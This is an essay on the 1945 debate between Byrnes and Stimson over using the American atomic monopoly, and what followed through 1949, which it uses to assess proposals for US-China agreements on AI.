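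Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they are likely to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, both of which they left unsettled in Shenzhen. On AI, it would be real progress if China confirmed the military promise in writing, or if the two governments agreed on a list of incidents that each must report. The United States would not need to widen its lead before pursuing either step.

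## What Byrnes and Stimson proposed in 1945

When the Second World War ended in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. James Byrnes, secretary of state since 3 July, wanted to settle the peace before discussing the bomb with the Soviet Union. Henry Stimson, who was responsible for the bomb project as secretary of war, came to believe that the United States should approach Moscow soon.

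### The American monopoly

The United States had very few bombs. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* quotes a July 1945 telegram in which officials forecast production of the type later dropped on Nagasaki: two in August, possibly three in September and, they hoped, seven or more in December. The Soviet Union had troops across Eastern Europe and could eventually build its own bomb. The American lead was therefore not decisive, although it was much clearer than the current lead over China in AI.

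Truman inherited Roosevelt's policy of sharing the atomic bomb project with Britain but not with the Soviet Union (Bernstein, 1975, *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*). In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to seek control of the ores they thought necessary for a bomb. The secrecy was far from complete, and Stimson had told Roosevelt in September 1943 that spies were already sending information to Russia. On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman promised in a national address to keep the secret until the world was no longer "lawless".

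The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell Moscow about the atomic bomb project and seek international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by project scientists in Chicago, warned that after a surprise atomic attack on Japan, other countries would hardly trust an American proposal to abolish such weapons.

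### Byrnes wanted a peace settlement first

Much of the evidence about Byrnes comes from other people's notes and memories, and several of those people opposed him. Truman, who did not oppose him at the time, wrote in memoirs published ten years later that Byrnes had told him in the spring of 1945 that the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms at the end of the war".

In late May, before Byrnes took office, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard visited him in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Truman's staff had sent Szilard there with a memorandum about the danger of an arms race. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls warning that Russia might soon become an atomic power if the United States used the bomb against Japan. Byrnes answered that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, said Russia had no uranium. Szilard replied that low-grade ore would be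 enough, and he doubted that anyone could responsibly rule out finding it in so large a country.

Byrnes was worried about the Russian troops in Hungary and Romania, and thought Russia might be "more manageable" if American military power impressed it. Szilard shared this worry but was astonished that Byrnes thought "rattling the bomb" would help. The phrase is Szilard's, and he recorded these memories years after the meeting, which had left him deeply depressed, so he may have made Byrnes sound blunter than he was. But the remark about uranium would explain why Byrnes was in no hurry. If Russia had no ore, the American monopoly would last a long time, and the United States could settle other matters first.

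Byrnes took the same position after Hiroshima. On 17 August, a scientific panel wrote to Stimson about future work in the field (*Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the panel's four members, had also proposed an international agreement. Byrnes asked George Harrison, an aide to Stimson, to tell Oppenheimer that an agreement was not practical for the time being and that the scientists should continue their work. Bernstein likewise finds that Byrnes was urging the scientists to build more powerful bombs. Harrison is a fairly good witness because he later sided with Byrnes on when to begin international discussions.

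Byrnes was about to meet the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, at a conference in London. On 4 September Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was counting on having the bomb "in his pocket" as "a great weapon to get through the thing". Stimson's assistant secretary, John McCloy, had a long discussion with Byrnes and came away with the same impression.

Both men disliked Byrnes's tactics. Bernstein nevertheless considers their evidence unambiguous, because Byrnes had nothing to gain by sounding militant in front of two advocates of moderation. That is a good reason to think Byrnes meant what he told them, though they could still have made his words sound more militant when they repeated them. It is unclear how Byrnes planned to use his advantage. Bernstein thinks that Byrnes had not decided, and that he assumed the bomb would work as a threat without his mentioning it.

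The best record of Byrnes's reasoning is the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). On 10 October, after returning from London, Byrnes told his colleagues that before the trip he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation in a planned message to Congress. He said his views were closest to Groves's. He argued that the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the future world situation to discuss cooperation. Before any international discussion of the bomb, he wanted to see whether the powers could "work out a decent peace".

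Byrnes had a reasonable case. An agreement on atomic energy would have been hard to write when the technology was so new, and a Soviet government that would not compromise over Eastern Europe might not have kept an agreement about bombs either. The Soviet Union also gave him some early encouragement in August, when it accepted a delay to an election in Bulgaria and a broader choice of parties. Bernstein thinks the bomb may have contributed to this.

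But Byrnes wanted the American atomic lead to help with other disputes, above all over Eastern Europe, whereas Aschenbrenner and McGuire want a lead in AI to produce an agreement about AI. In October, Byrnes gave no terms for an atomic agreement and no deadline for reaching a peace good enough to start discussing one.

### How Stimson changed sides

Stimson, too, had once wanted to use the bomb to bargain. On 31 December 1944 he told Roosevelt that the United States should not confide in the Russians until it was sure of "a real quid pro quo". He did not think the secret would last but thought it was too early to share. In a memorandum to Truman on 25 April 1945, he wrote that it was practically certain that the United States could not remain the only country with the bomb indefinitely.

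In July, Stimson went to Potsdam, where Truman was meeting Stalin and Churchill. He was struck by the atmosphere of repression in the Russian-occupied part of Germany, and concluded that the basic obstacle to good relations was the Soviet Union's secret police and lack of free speech. He argued in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* that no world organisation could control the bomb effectively if one of its leading members was a police state.

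He gave two reasons for distrusting agreements with such a government. People in a system controlled from above were bound to be suspicious of outsiders. Policy in an autocracy also depended on the life of one man, so a successor might abandon whatever the previous leader had agreed to. (Chinese observers now make the second complaint about American presidents.)

Stimson saw an opportunity in the Soviet constitution of 1936, which promised free speech and a free press that Soviet citizens did not have. He suggested making American concessions on territory, loans and military bases conditional on reform. He also wanted the government to consider whether it could safely share anything about the bomb before Stalin put the constitution into effect. If it could not, he thought the United States should go slowly and look for ways to use its head start, and Russia's wish to take part, to encourage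 a freer Soviet Union.

Stimson wanted to use the lead more ambitiously than Byrnes did, because he hoped to change how the Soviet government treated its own people. His proposal resembles Amodei's coalition, which China could join only by giving up tools of repression. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, agreed with Stimson's diagnosis but was pessimistic about getting the Soviet Union to change.

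Stimson gave Truman the paper but warned him that it did not contain his "matured opinions". According to Stimson's diary, Truman said he agreed with it. That may not mean much, because Bernstein finds that Truman sometimes agreed politely with the elderly secretary and then did something else.

Less than two months later, Stimson had given up the plan. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, explained why in a covering letter dated 11 September. He still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer, but he now thought Moscow would resent any demand for internal reform so much that reform would become less likely. He thought change would come slowly and that the United States should not wait for it before raising the subject of the bomb. He also expected a closer relationship over the bomb to speed up reform, which reversed the order he had proposed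 in July.

In reaching this conclusion, Stimson was predicting how a proud and suspicious government would respond to pressure, much as Harriman had in July. The United States had not yet tried offering Moscow a share in atomic energy in return for free speech, and the London conference was only beginning.

Stimson had also left one of his earlier objections unanswered. In July he had argued that a police state could not be a reliable partner, and the Soviet Union was still a police state in September. He had a good reason to stop demanding Soviet reform, but he still needed a reason to expect Stalin to keep an agreement without it.

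### The memorandum of 11 September

Stimson began the memorandum with the bomb's effect on Soviet leaders. He wrote that many people saw the bomb as a counterweight to Russian influence in Europe, and that the Soviet government had surely noticed. Britain was already a partner in the project. If the United States and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, he expected the Soviet Union to work feverishly on its own bomb in a secret and "rather desperate" arms race. He saw evidence that this work might already have begun.

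Stimson then asked how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority" in the hope of getting its way at the peace talks. This directly challenged Byrnes's approach. Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need four to twenty years to learn to produce a bomb, but the exact time mattered much less to him than whether the Soviet Union was a willing partner by then.

Stimson thought waiting was riskier than approaching Moscow immediately. If the United States made an early approach, it would be gambling on Soviet good faith, and the Russians might start producing bombs a little sooner. But if it kept negotiating about other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and the Russians would work harder to build a bomb. Once they had built one in that spirit, they would be much less likely to agree to the controls that both countries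 might desperately need.

Suppose a lasting agreement would benefit the United States by 100 units, and a slightly earlier Soviet bomb would harm it by 5. An early approach is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a lasting agreement by more than 5 percentage points. Stimson wanted a bargain that would save civilisation "not for five or for twenty years, but forever", so he would presumably have valued an agreement at far more than 100 and accepted an even smaller increase in the chance of getting one. But if Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans did, an early approach would not raise that chance at all.

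Stimson's main answer to that doubt was a lesson from his own life, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". This is the weakest step in his argument. Trust may help between colleagues who will go on working together, but Stalin could have accepted American trust and secretly built a bomb anyway. But Stimson's case does not depend entirely on the maxim, because threats could make Stalin less willing to agree even if trust could not make him reliable.

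Stimson also considered treating the bomb as governments had treated poison gas, with each country keeping its secrets, trying to stay ahead and relying on caution to prevent the weapon's use. He rejected this because he saw the bomb as only the first step in a new control over nature that was too revolutionary and dangerous for the old methods.

His alternative was a direct approach, in which the United States, after talking to Britain, would take a proposal straight to Moscow. Its possible terms were:

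- The United States would stop improving and making atomic bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same.
- It would impound the bombs it already had, if all three governments promised that none would use one in war without the consent of the others.
- The three might also share future commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

The rule on consent would have given Stalin a veto over any American use of the bomb in war, a right Britain already had under the Quebec Agreement. The United States would have impounded only a small stockpile, but by halting production it would have given up the chance to build a large one while the Soviet Union had none.

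The Soviet Union would also have made a sacrifice by stopping work before it had a single bomb, while the Americans kept their impounded bombs and knew how to make more. If the United States later broke the agreement, it would have started far ahead. Salib expects China to reject a deal that fixes it permanently in second place, and Stalin could have raised the same objection to Stimson's terms.

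Stimson also did not propose inspections or explain how the United States would find out whether the Soviet Union had stopped, even though he expected any race to be secret. To address this problem, Scher and colleagues at MIRI make inspection the centre of their draft AI agreement.

Stimson thought the manner of the approach mattered more than anything else in the programme. He wanted the offer to come from the United States, with British backing. He thought Moscow would not take a proposal seriously if it came from a group that included many small nations, and that a conference would bury it in loose debate. He also did not want the offer to follow a series of open or implied threats at the peace talks. Once the three powers had agreed, they could bring in France and China, and finally make the agreement part of the United Nations.

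Stimson and Byrnes both expected the American achievement in building the bomb to help in negotiations. The world credited the United States with producing it, and Stimson called this "a most potent lever" for getting the Soviets to accept his proposals. He would have used it to get an agreement about the bomb itself, and would have offered restraint in return. Byrnes hoped the achievement would win Soviet concessions on the peace while the United States went on building bombs.

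The memorandum left Byrnes some flexibility even on timing. Stimson argued against delay, but he proposed to make the approach "just as soon as our immediate political considerations make it appropriate". A secretary of state in the middle of difficult negotiations could easily have said that it was not yet appropriate.

### The cabinet discusses the secret

Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Byrnes was in London, so his deputy, Dean Acheson, represented the State Department. The Truman Library has White House notes of the discussion in *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945).

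Stimson opened by distinguishing the science of atomic energy from the industry needed to make bombs. He said the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Acheson agreed and saw no alternative, although Byrnes, Acheson's chief, had asked Stimson not to recommend international talks.

Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson objected that if the United States gave this information away, then to be consistent it should also give away information about all its other weapons. He asked whether it would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that Americans had scrapped their navy after an earlier war and then slept until Japan attacked. If they gave away the secret of the bomb, he said, they might as well forget about compulsory military training and adequate armed forces.

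Vinson was answering a proposal that was not in Stimson's memorandum. Stimson had suggested a conditional halt to bomb work, shared control over the bomb's use, and an exchange of information only on the civilian benefits of atomic energy. The United States would have gained a great deal from those terms, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop work on its own bomb.

Truman tried to correct the misunderstanding by saying that the government was considering an exchange of scientific, not industrial, knowledge, but this kept the discussion on what the United States might reveal. The notes contain nothing about a halt, impounded bombs or the three-power rule on use, though they are brief and may leave things out. Stimson may have contributed to the focus on disclosure by starting with the secret.

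Those present divided as follows, according to the Truman Library notes.

| Position | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Agreed with Stimson | Acheson, Patterson, Schwellenbach, Fleming, McNutt, Blandford |
| Sympathetic to his view | Hannegan, Wallace, Fortas |
| Wanted more time | Krug, Snyder, McKellar |
| Disagreed with Stimson | Vinson, Clark, Anderson |
| Raised other considerations | Forrestal, Crowley |

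Stimson had more supporters than opponents, but it is hard to know what his supporters were agreeing to. Some may have meant to support talks with Moscow, and others sharing science. Julius Krug, who ran the War Production Board, agreed with Stimson but wanted to put off any decision for six months to let people cool off, which would have given Byrnes much of the delay he wanted.

Among the opponents, Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying "a big stick", and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson thought the country should keep the atomic secret. Abe Fortas of the Interior Department doubted that it could. He said the secret would not last long once industry began to use atomic energy, and that protecting it would hold industry back. Truman thought relations with Russia and Britain were improving, and said that a lasting peace required mutual trust.

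### The written opinions

Truman asked those present for their views in writing. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, replied in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He endorsed the terms that had dropped out of the discussion: the halt, the impounding of existing bombs and the rule that all three powers must consent to any use. He also pointed out that Stimson had not recommended telling Russia or anyone else how to make atomic weapons.

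Patterson attributed the estimate of four to twenty years to the scientists, industrialists and army officers closest to the project, who had no doubt that Russia could build a bomb in that time without American help. He concluded that the monopoly would last twenty years at most, and that the United States should therefore try to prevent an arms race even though it would start with an advantage. The scientists had also advised Stimson that a war fought with the weapons such a race might produce could end civilisation.

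Acheson also sent Truman a memorandum, which the archive summarises in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). He considered secrecy futile because scientists in many countries already knew the theory. He also warned that Moscow might see the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada as hostile. He wanted to exchange scientific information gradually and cooperate on atomic power. The participating countries would stop developing weapons, with enough inspection for each to trust the others.

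Acheson's proposal for inspection filled the largest gap in Stimson's plan. He also addressed the fear of giving away the secret by proposing to approach the Soviet Union without disclosing anything substantial that wasn't already public. Washington could have found out whether Moscow was interested before deciding what to share. Acheson wanted Truman to explain the policy to Congress and the public, and to ask Congress for any legislation an agreement required.

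These arguments did not persuade everyone. At the meeting on 10 October, Navy Secretary James Forrestal asked whether the United States was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". Harrison agreed with Byrnes that it was too early for international discussions, but sided with Stimson on who should have ultimate authority. Truman had already raised international control in his 3 October message to Congress. Byrnes expected Molotov to cite the message at future meetings, and told his colleagues he would plead with the president not to push the question.

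## What became of the two approaches between 1945 and 1949

James Byrnes tried his approach first. On 11 September 1945, the date on Stimson's memorandum, the foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met in London to begin work on the peace treaties. Byrnes wanted Vyacheslav Molotov to accept more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. The conference broke up three weeks later without an agreement, and Byrnes had won no concession there despite the American atomic monopoly.

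### How Molotov handled the unspoken threat

According to notes that Bernstein quotes, Molotov himself raised the subject on 13 September, jokingly asking Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that Southerners carried their artillery in the hip pocket, and that he would pull out a bomb and use it if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov laughed. A few nights later he said that Byrnes had two advantages he could not match, eloquence and the atomic bomb. He also said, in an apparently deliberate slip, that the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and a colleague hurried him out of the room.

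Bernstein thinks Molotov's jokes betrayed Soviet fear. They probably did, but they were also good tactics. Byrnes was counting on never having to state his threat. Once Molotov had joked about it in company, Byrnes had to either threaten him openly or let the matter drop, and he had no threat he could carry out. When Truman's budget director reminded him on 5 October that he had an atomic bomb up his sleeve, Truman replied that he was not sure it could ever be used. Bernstein presumes he meant that Americans would not tolerate atomic war over Eastern Europe.

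Stimson had predicted that negotiating with the bomb on display would make the Soviets more distrustful, and several Western observers thought this had happened. Averell Harriman reported from Moscow that the bomb had suddenly offset the power of the Red Army and had probably revived the Soviets' old insecurity, which partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness at the London conference. British Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Truman that the bomb had "overshadowed" the conference. Dana Wilgress, the Canadian envoy in Moscow, argued more cautiously, in a dispatch summarised in the University of Toronto Libraries' *14 November 1945, No. 462*, that the bomb was one of several causes that had together reduced Soviet interest in cooperation, including the rise of a "tough school" in Washington.

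These men inferred Soviet motives from Soviet behaviour, which was often ambiguous. On 6 November, for example, Molotov promised in a speech that the Soviet Union would have atomic energy "and many other things, too". Harriman took this as a boast about weapons, and Bernstein also takes the speech to imply that the Soviet Union had them. But a letter in The Spectator's *Russia and Atomic Energy* (1945) pointed out that the remark came in a passage about peaceful reconstruction.

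Byrnes publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a threat, but privately he was changing course. On 23 November he suggested that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers meet in Moscow in December, with atomic energy on the agenda. He had wanted a decent peace before any atomic talks, but within about three months of arriving in London he was proposing talks without one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history written to draw lessons for AI, argue that he changed course because he realised the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

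### A commission, but no halt

By then Truman had committed himself to some form of international control. On 15 November he, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, had called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. They offered to exchange basic science with other countries, but would share industrial know-how only once there were enforceable safeguards against its military use. Stimson had wanted to approach Moscow first, but the three leaders made their declaration publicly without doing so.

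The Moscow conference was closer to what Stimson had in mind, since three powers were meeting privately and the Americans brought the proposal. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) show that Molotov accepted the American plan for a commission on 22 December, four days after Byrnes presented it. He wanted one change, which was for the commission to work under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

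Byrnes agreed that the commission should report to the Council, but not that the Council should direct its work. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record his fear that the commission could do nothing without the Council's instructions. British Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin suggested that the Council instruct it only on matters affecting security. That evening Stalin complained to Byrnes that the Soviet government had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and asked for only one-tenth of its own. The ministers settled on something close to Bevin's wording.

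Stalin had conceded very little by accepting the nine-tenths. The commission could study the problem and make recommendations, but had no power to stop anyone from building a bomb. His acceptance shows that he was willing to talk about atomic control in December 1945, even after the quarrels in London, but he might still have refused to give up a weapon.

Byrnes also made some progress on the Balkans. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the United States Delegation at the Moscow Conference*, Stalin said he might suggest that Romania add two ministers from opposition parties, though not the parties' best-known leaders. He also agreed to advise Bulgaria to include some members of a "loyal opposition". In return, Byrnes was prepared to recognise both governments. Byrnes had a critical report on the two countries and said he would have to publish it if he and Stalin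 could not agree. Stalin replied that he would have the Soviet writer Ilya Ehrenburg publish his own impressions.

The United States had the same atomic monopoly in Moscow as in London, so the monopoly alone cannot explain why Byrnes got more the second time. He did so mainly by asking for less, since adding two ministers to the Romanian government would not loosen Soviet control of the country. The London conference had also collapsed over a procedural decision made on its first day, and in Moscow Molotov got Byrnes to agree that this decision was no longer valid.

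The following table compares what Stimson proposed with what the governments later offered one another.

| Proposal | How it reached Moscow | What would happen to American bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Direct American offer, backed by Britain | Production stops and existing bombs are impounded if the Soviet Union and Britain agree to matching limits |
| Three-power declaration, November 1945 | Public statement | No change until safeguards exist |
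| Moscow agreement, December 1945 | Talks among three foreign ministers | No change while a commission studies the problem |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Speech to the UN commission | The United States gives them up at the end, once controls work |
| Gromyko Plan, June 1946 | Soviet counterproposal at the UN | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Nobody ever presented Stimson's terms to Stalin. In Moscow, Byrnes came close to Stimson's method, but he did not offer to stop making bombs, and his visit followed the "near threats" that Stimson had wanted to avoid.

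### The Baruch Plan as a leader's offer

The American government knew its advantage in atomic weapons would not last. A 1946 paper in the State Department's published records warned that this preeminence "will wane with the passage of time" and urged action before other countries had atomic weapons of their own. The question was which country would have to make concessions first.

A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced a plan in March 1946. Oppenheimer and the other consultants who wrote most of it did not think inspection alone would work, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no country would be left with all of them. Spreading the plants was an early answer to the commitment problem, much like the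 idea of building data centres in China.

Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch opened with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", according to Williams's 2005 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He kept the international authority but left most mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded swift punishment of violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode, the earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

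Baruch's order of events was harder for Moscow to accept. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could collect the information and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same objection at the time, saying that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch's plan required Moscow to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue.

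Suppose that Moscow valued a completed agreement at 10 and a bomb of its own at 6, and that it would lose 4 if the Americans withdrew after the survey. If q is the chance that the Americans would complete the process, accepting is worth 10q − 4(1 − q), or 14q − 4, which is more than the bomb is worth only if q is above about 71%. If the Americans had given up something of equal value at each stage, so that Moscow lost nothing when they withdrew, a chance above 60% would have been enough. A fairer sequence would have helped, but Moscow would still have needed considerable confidence in the United States.

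It had little reason for such confidence. Zaidi and Dafoe report that most historians think Baruch and his colleagues preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. A House Foreign Affairs Committee study of the 1970s describes the Baruch Plan as "an early, serious attempt" at international control, but the historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946.

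The Soviet proposal reversed the sequence. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, and it would have had to destroy them with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Historians think Moscow expected a refusal and mainly wanted propaganda and information about the American programme.

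The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, which mattered less than the sequence. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

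The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel in this period to the offer Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make over superintelligence. The United States, which then had a monopoly on atomic weapons, asked the Soviet Union to give up its own weapons project and offered to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Baruch's terms were more generous than Aschenbrenner's in one respect, since the United States would eventually have surrendered its own weapons, but the Soviet Union still refused.

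Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead was never decisive, and the small number of bombs supports this. The United States had about seven in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, while Stalin had a large army within reach of Western Europe. The refusal therefore shows that a monopoly is not enough to make a rival accept terms, but not how Stalin would have answered if the United States had been able to disarm him.

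American officials also knew little about the lead they were relying on. Secrecy was so tight that military planners in January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 bombs. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few bombs there were. A government that hides its capabilities from its own officials may overestimate what it can demand.

### Whether Stalin would have accepted an early halt

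On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's State Defence Committee put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of the secret police. The order gave the highest priority to work that had been going on at a smaller scale since 1943. Stimson signed his memorandum three weeks later, so even if Truman had sent him to Moscow the next day, Stimson would have been asking Stalin to reverse a decision he had just made.

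Soviet espionage had weakened the American position further. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the American project with the British team, passed information to Moscow, so Stalin knew his allies were building the bomb and keeping it from him. The spying made Stimson's proposal less risky in one way, because the secrets the United States was guarding had already leaked, but it also made Stalin less likely to accept. He had good reason to think his scientists could copy the American design, so accepting would have meant giving up a bomb he expected to get.

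The historians who have worked most with Soviet sources doubt that Stalin would have accepted international control of the bomb. Drawing on David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, and other works, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to agree to any form of control. Craig and Radchenko find that he did not seem to fear an arms race and thought he could catch up, or offset the American bombs with larger conventional forces. To him, "scientific exchange" meant getting information out of the Americans. He also opposed letting in foreign inspectors.

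Bernstein is more hopeful, but his claim is limited. He calls American wartime policy on the bomb one of several missed opportunities to reach limited agreements and to test whether the Soviet Union would cooperate. He thinks the alliance would have broken down anyway, but that without the bomb the two countries might have settled into an uneasy truce with less fear. He published this in 1975, long before historians could use the Soviet archives, and his evidence about Soviet feelings comes largely from Western diplomats and journalists.

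Bernstein and the later historians disagree less than it may seem. A Soviet government determined to build a bomb might still have accepted a smaller agreement, such as an exchange of scientific visits. If it had refused, Washington would still have learned something in 1945 that it instead spent the next year finding out.

Soviet records show that Stalin ordered a full-scale project and that his advisers distrusted international control. In 1946 the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation at the UN, warned that any controlling organisation would in practice probably be American. Nobody offered Stalin a real American halt, so historians have to infer his answer from his other decisions. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If that understanding was part of Stalin's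 reasoning, a halt might have affected it, though Gromyko evidently did not think so.

Stimson's advice may have been good even if the historians' pessimism is justified. On the invented figures used earlier for his argument, an early approach was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a lasting agreement by more than 5 percentage points. If there was only a 10% chance that Stalin was open to persuasion, and an approach would have raised the chance of agreement by 60 points if he was, the overall gain would have been 6 points, slightly above that threshold.

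That calculation considers only the harm from a slightly earlier Soviet bomb, but an actual halt could have done much more harm. Stimson's terms included no inspections, so Stalin could have signed and kept building in secret. When the Soviets first tested a bomb, the United States would have had only the handful it had impounded in 1945 instead of more than 100. The historian John Lewis Gaddis also argues that Truman gave away bargaining strength in late 1945 merely by committing himself to international control. The case for sounding out Moscow early, as Acheson suggested, is therefore much stronger than the case for the halt.

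### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, two weeks short of four years after Stimson's memorandum.

| Source of the estimate | When made | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | September 1944 | Within four years |
| Experts advising Stimson | September 1945 | 1949 to 1965 |
| General Groves | From November 1945 | About 20 years later |
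| Pincher war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

The test came at the bottom of Stimson's range. Patterson had described that range as the time the Soviets would need without American help, but they had a good deal of help from spies' reports and from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to Moscow.

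Groves based his own estimate partly on uranium. He believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good ore, and that the Soviet Union could not quickly learn to use poor ore. Few people could check this, because the buying programme was secret. Byrnes repeated the argument to Szilard in 1945, and Truman also got his belief in a long monopoly from Groves. In 1948 Groves was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

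The Soviet Union could afford to build an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. An equally expensive programme spread over four years would therefore have taken less than 2% of output each year. One historian thinks the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, but a government that considered the bomb vital could have afforded even twice the price.

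By August 1949 the United States had neither a monopoly on the bomb nor the willing partner Stimson had hoped for. Byrnes's supporters could say that the bomb had at least helped protect Western Europe while American armies went home, and many officials believed this at the time. This is a serious argument for having the bomb, but it is different from Byrnes's hope that the bomb would improve the peace terms.

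### Churchill's deadline

Winston Churchill, by then leader of the opposition in Britain, thought the West was wasting its advantage. In speeches in January and October 1948, he called for a settlement with the Soviet Union, arguing that the Western countries were more likely to get a lasting one without bloodshed if they presented their demands while they had the bomb and the Soviets did not.

Churchill shared Byrnes's wish to use the monopoly to settle wider political disputes and Stimson's belief that time was short. Among today's strategies, the closest to his is the China Books Review proposal to set rules before China catches up, although that essay calls for American restraint and Churchill wanted the United States to press its demands.

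He had little to press them with. Fifty bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew little about where anything was in the Soviet Union, and Soviet atomic plants were far apart. If Stalin had refused to settle, the West would have had to back down or start a war it was not ready to fight.

In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed such an ultimatum, under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviets had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who feared that a later war would be far worse, also favoured this, according to someone who heard one of his speeches.

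In the late 1940s the United States was the declining state of Fearon's model, because its atomic monopoly was about to end. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest several reasons why it did not attack. The public was tired of war, a strike on the Soviet nuclear plants would probably have led to a general war, and many officials thought they could contain the Soviet Union by diplomacy and economic aid. Officials also overestimated how long their lead would last, so they saw no urgent need to act. Ignorance of Soviet progress may have helped keep the peace, which is a reason to doubt that better intelligence about a rival's AI would be purely stabilising.

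### Did American strength produce nonproliferation?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner bases his strategy on the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation, which he credits to American power and offers of help with peaceful nuclear energy.

The dates do not fit the part of his plan about the main rival. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, more than four years after the first Soviet test. By the time governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The treaty did not limit the Soviet arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the treaty together, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. China, the main rival in today's version of the argument, tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power.

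Aschenbrenner is right in a narrower case, since a leader's offer can work on countries that have no weapon and want protection or technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. American power helped limit the spread, above all by protecting allies such as West Germany and Japan, which might otherwise have built their own. Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, also credits the American lead in civilian nuclear technology, which gave Washington something to trade. This history suggests that the United States might persuade many third countries to give up superintelligence projects, perhaps with China's help, but it is little evidence that China would give up its own.

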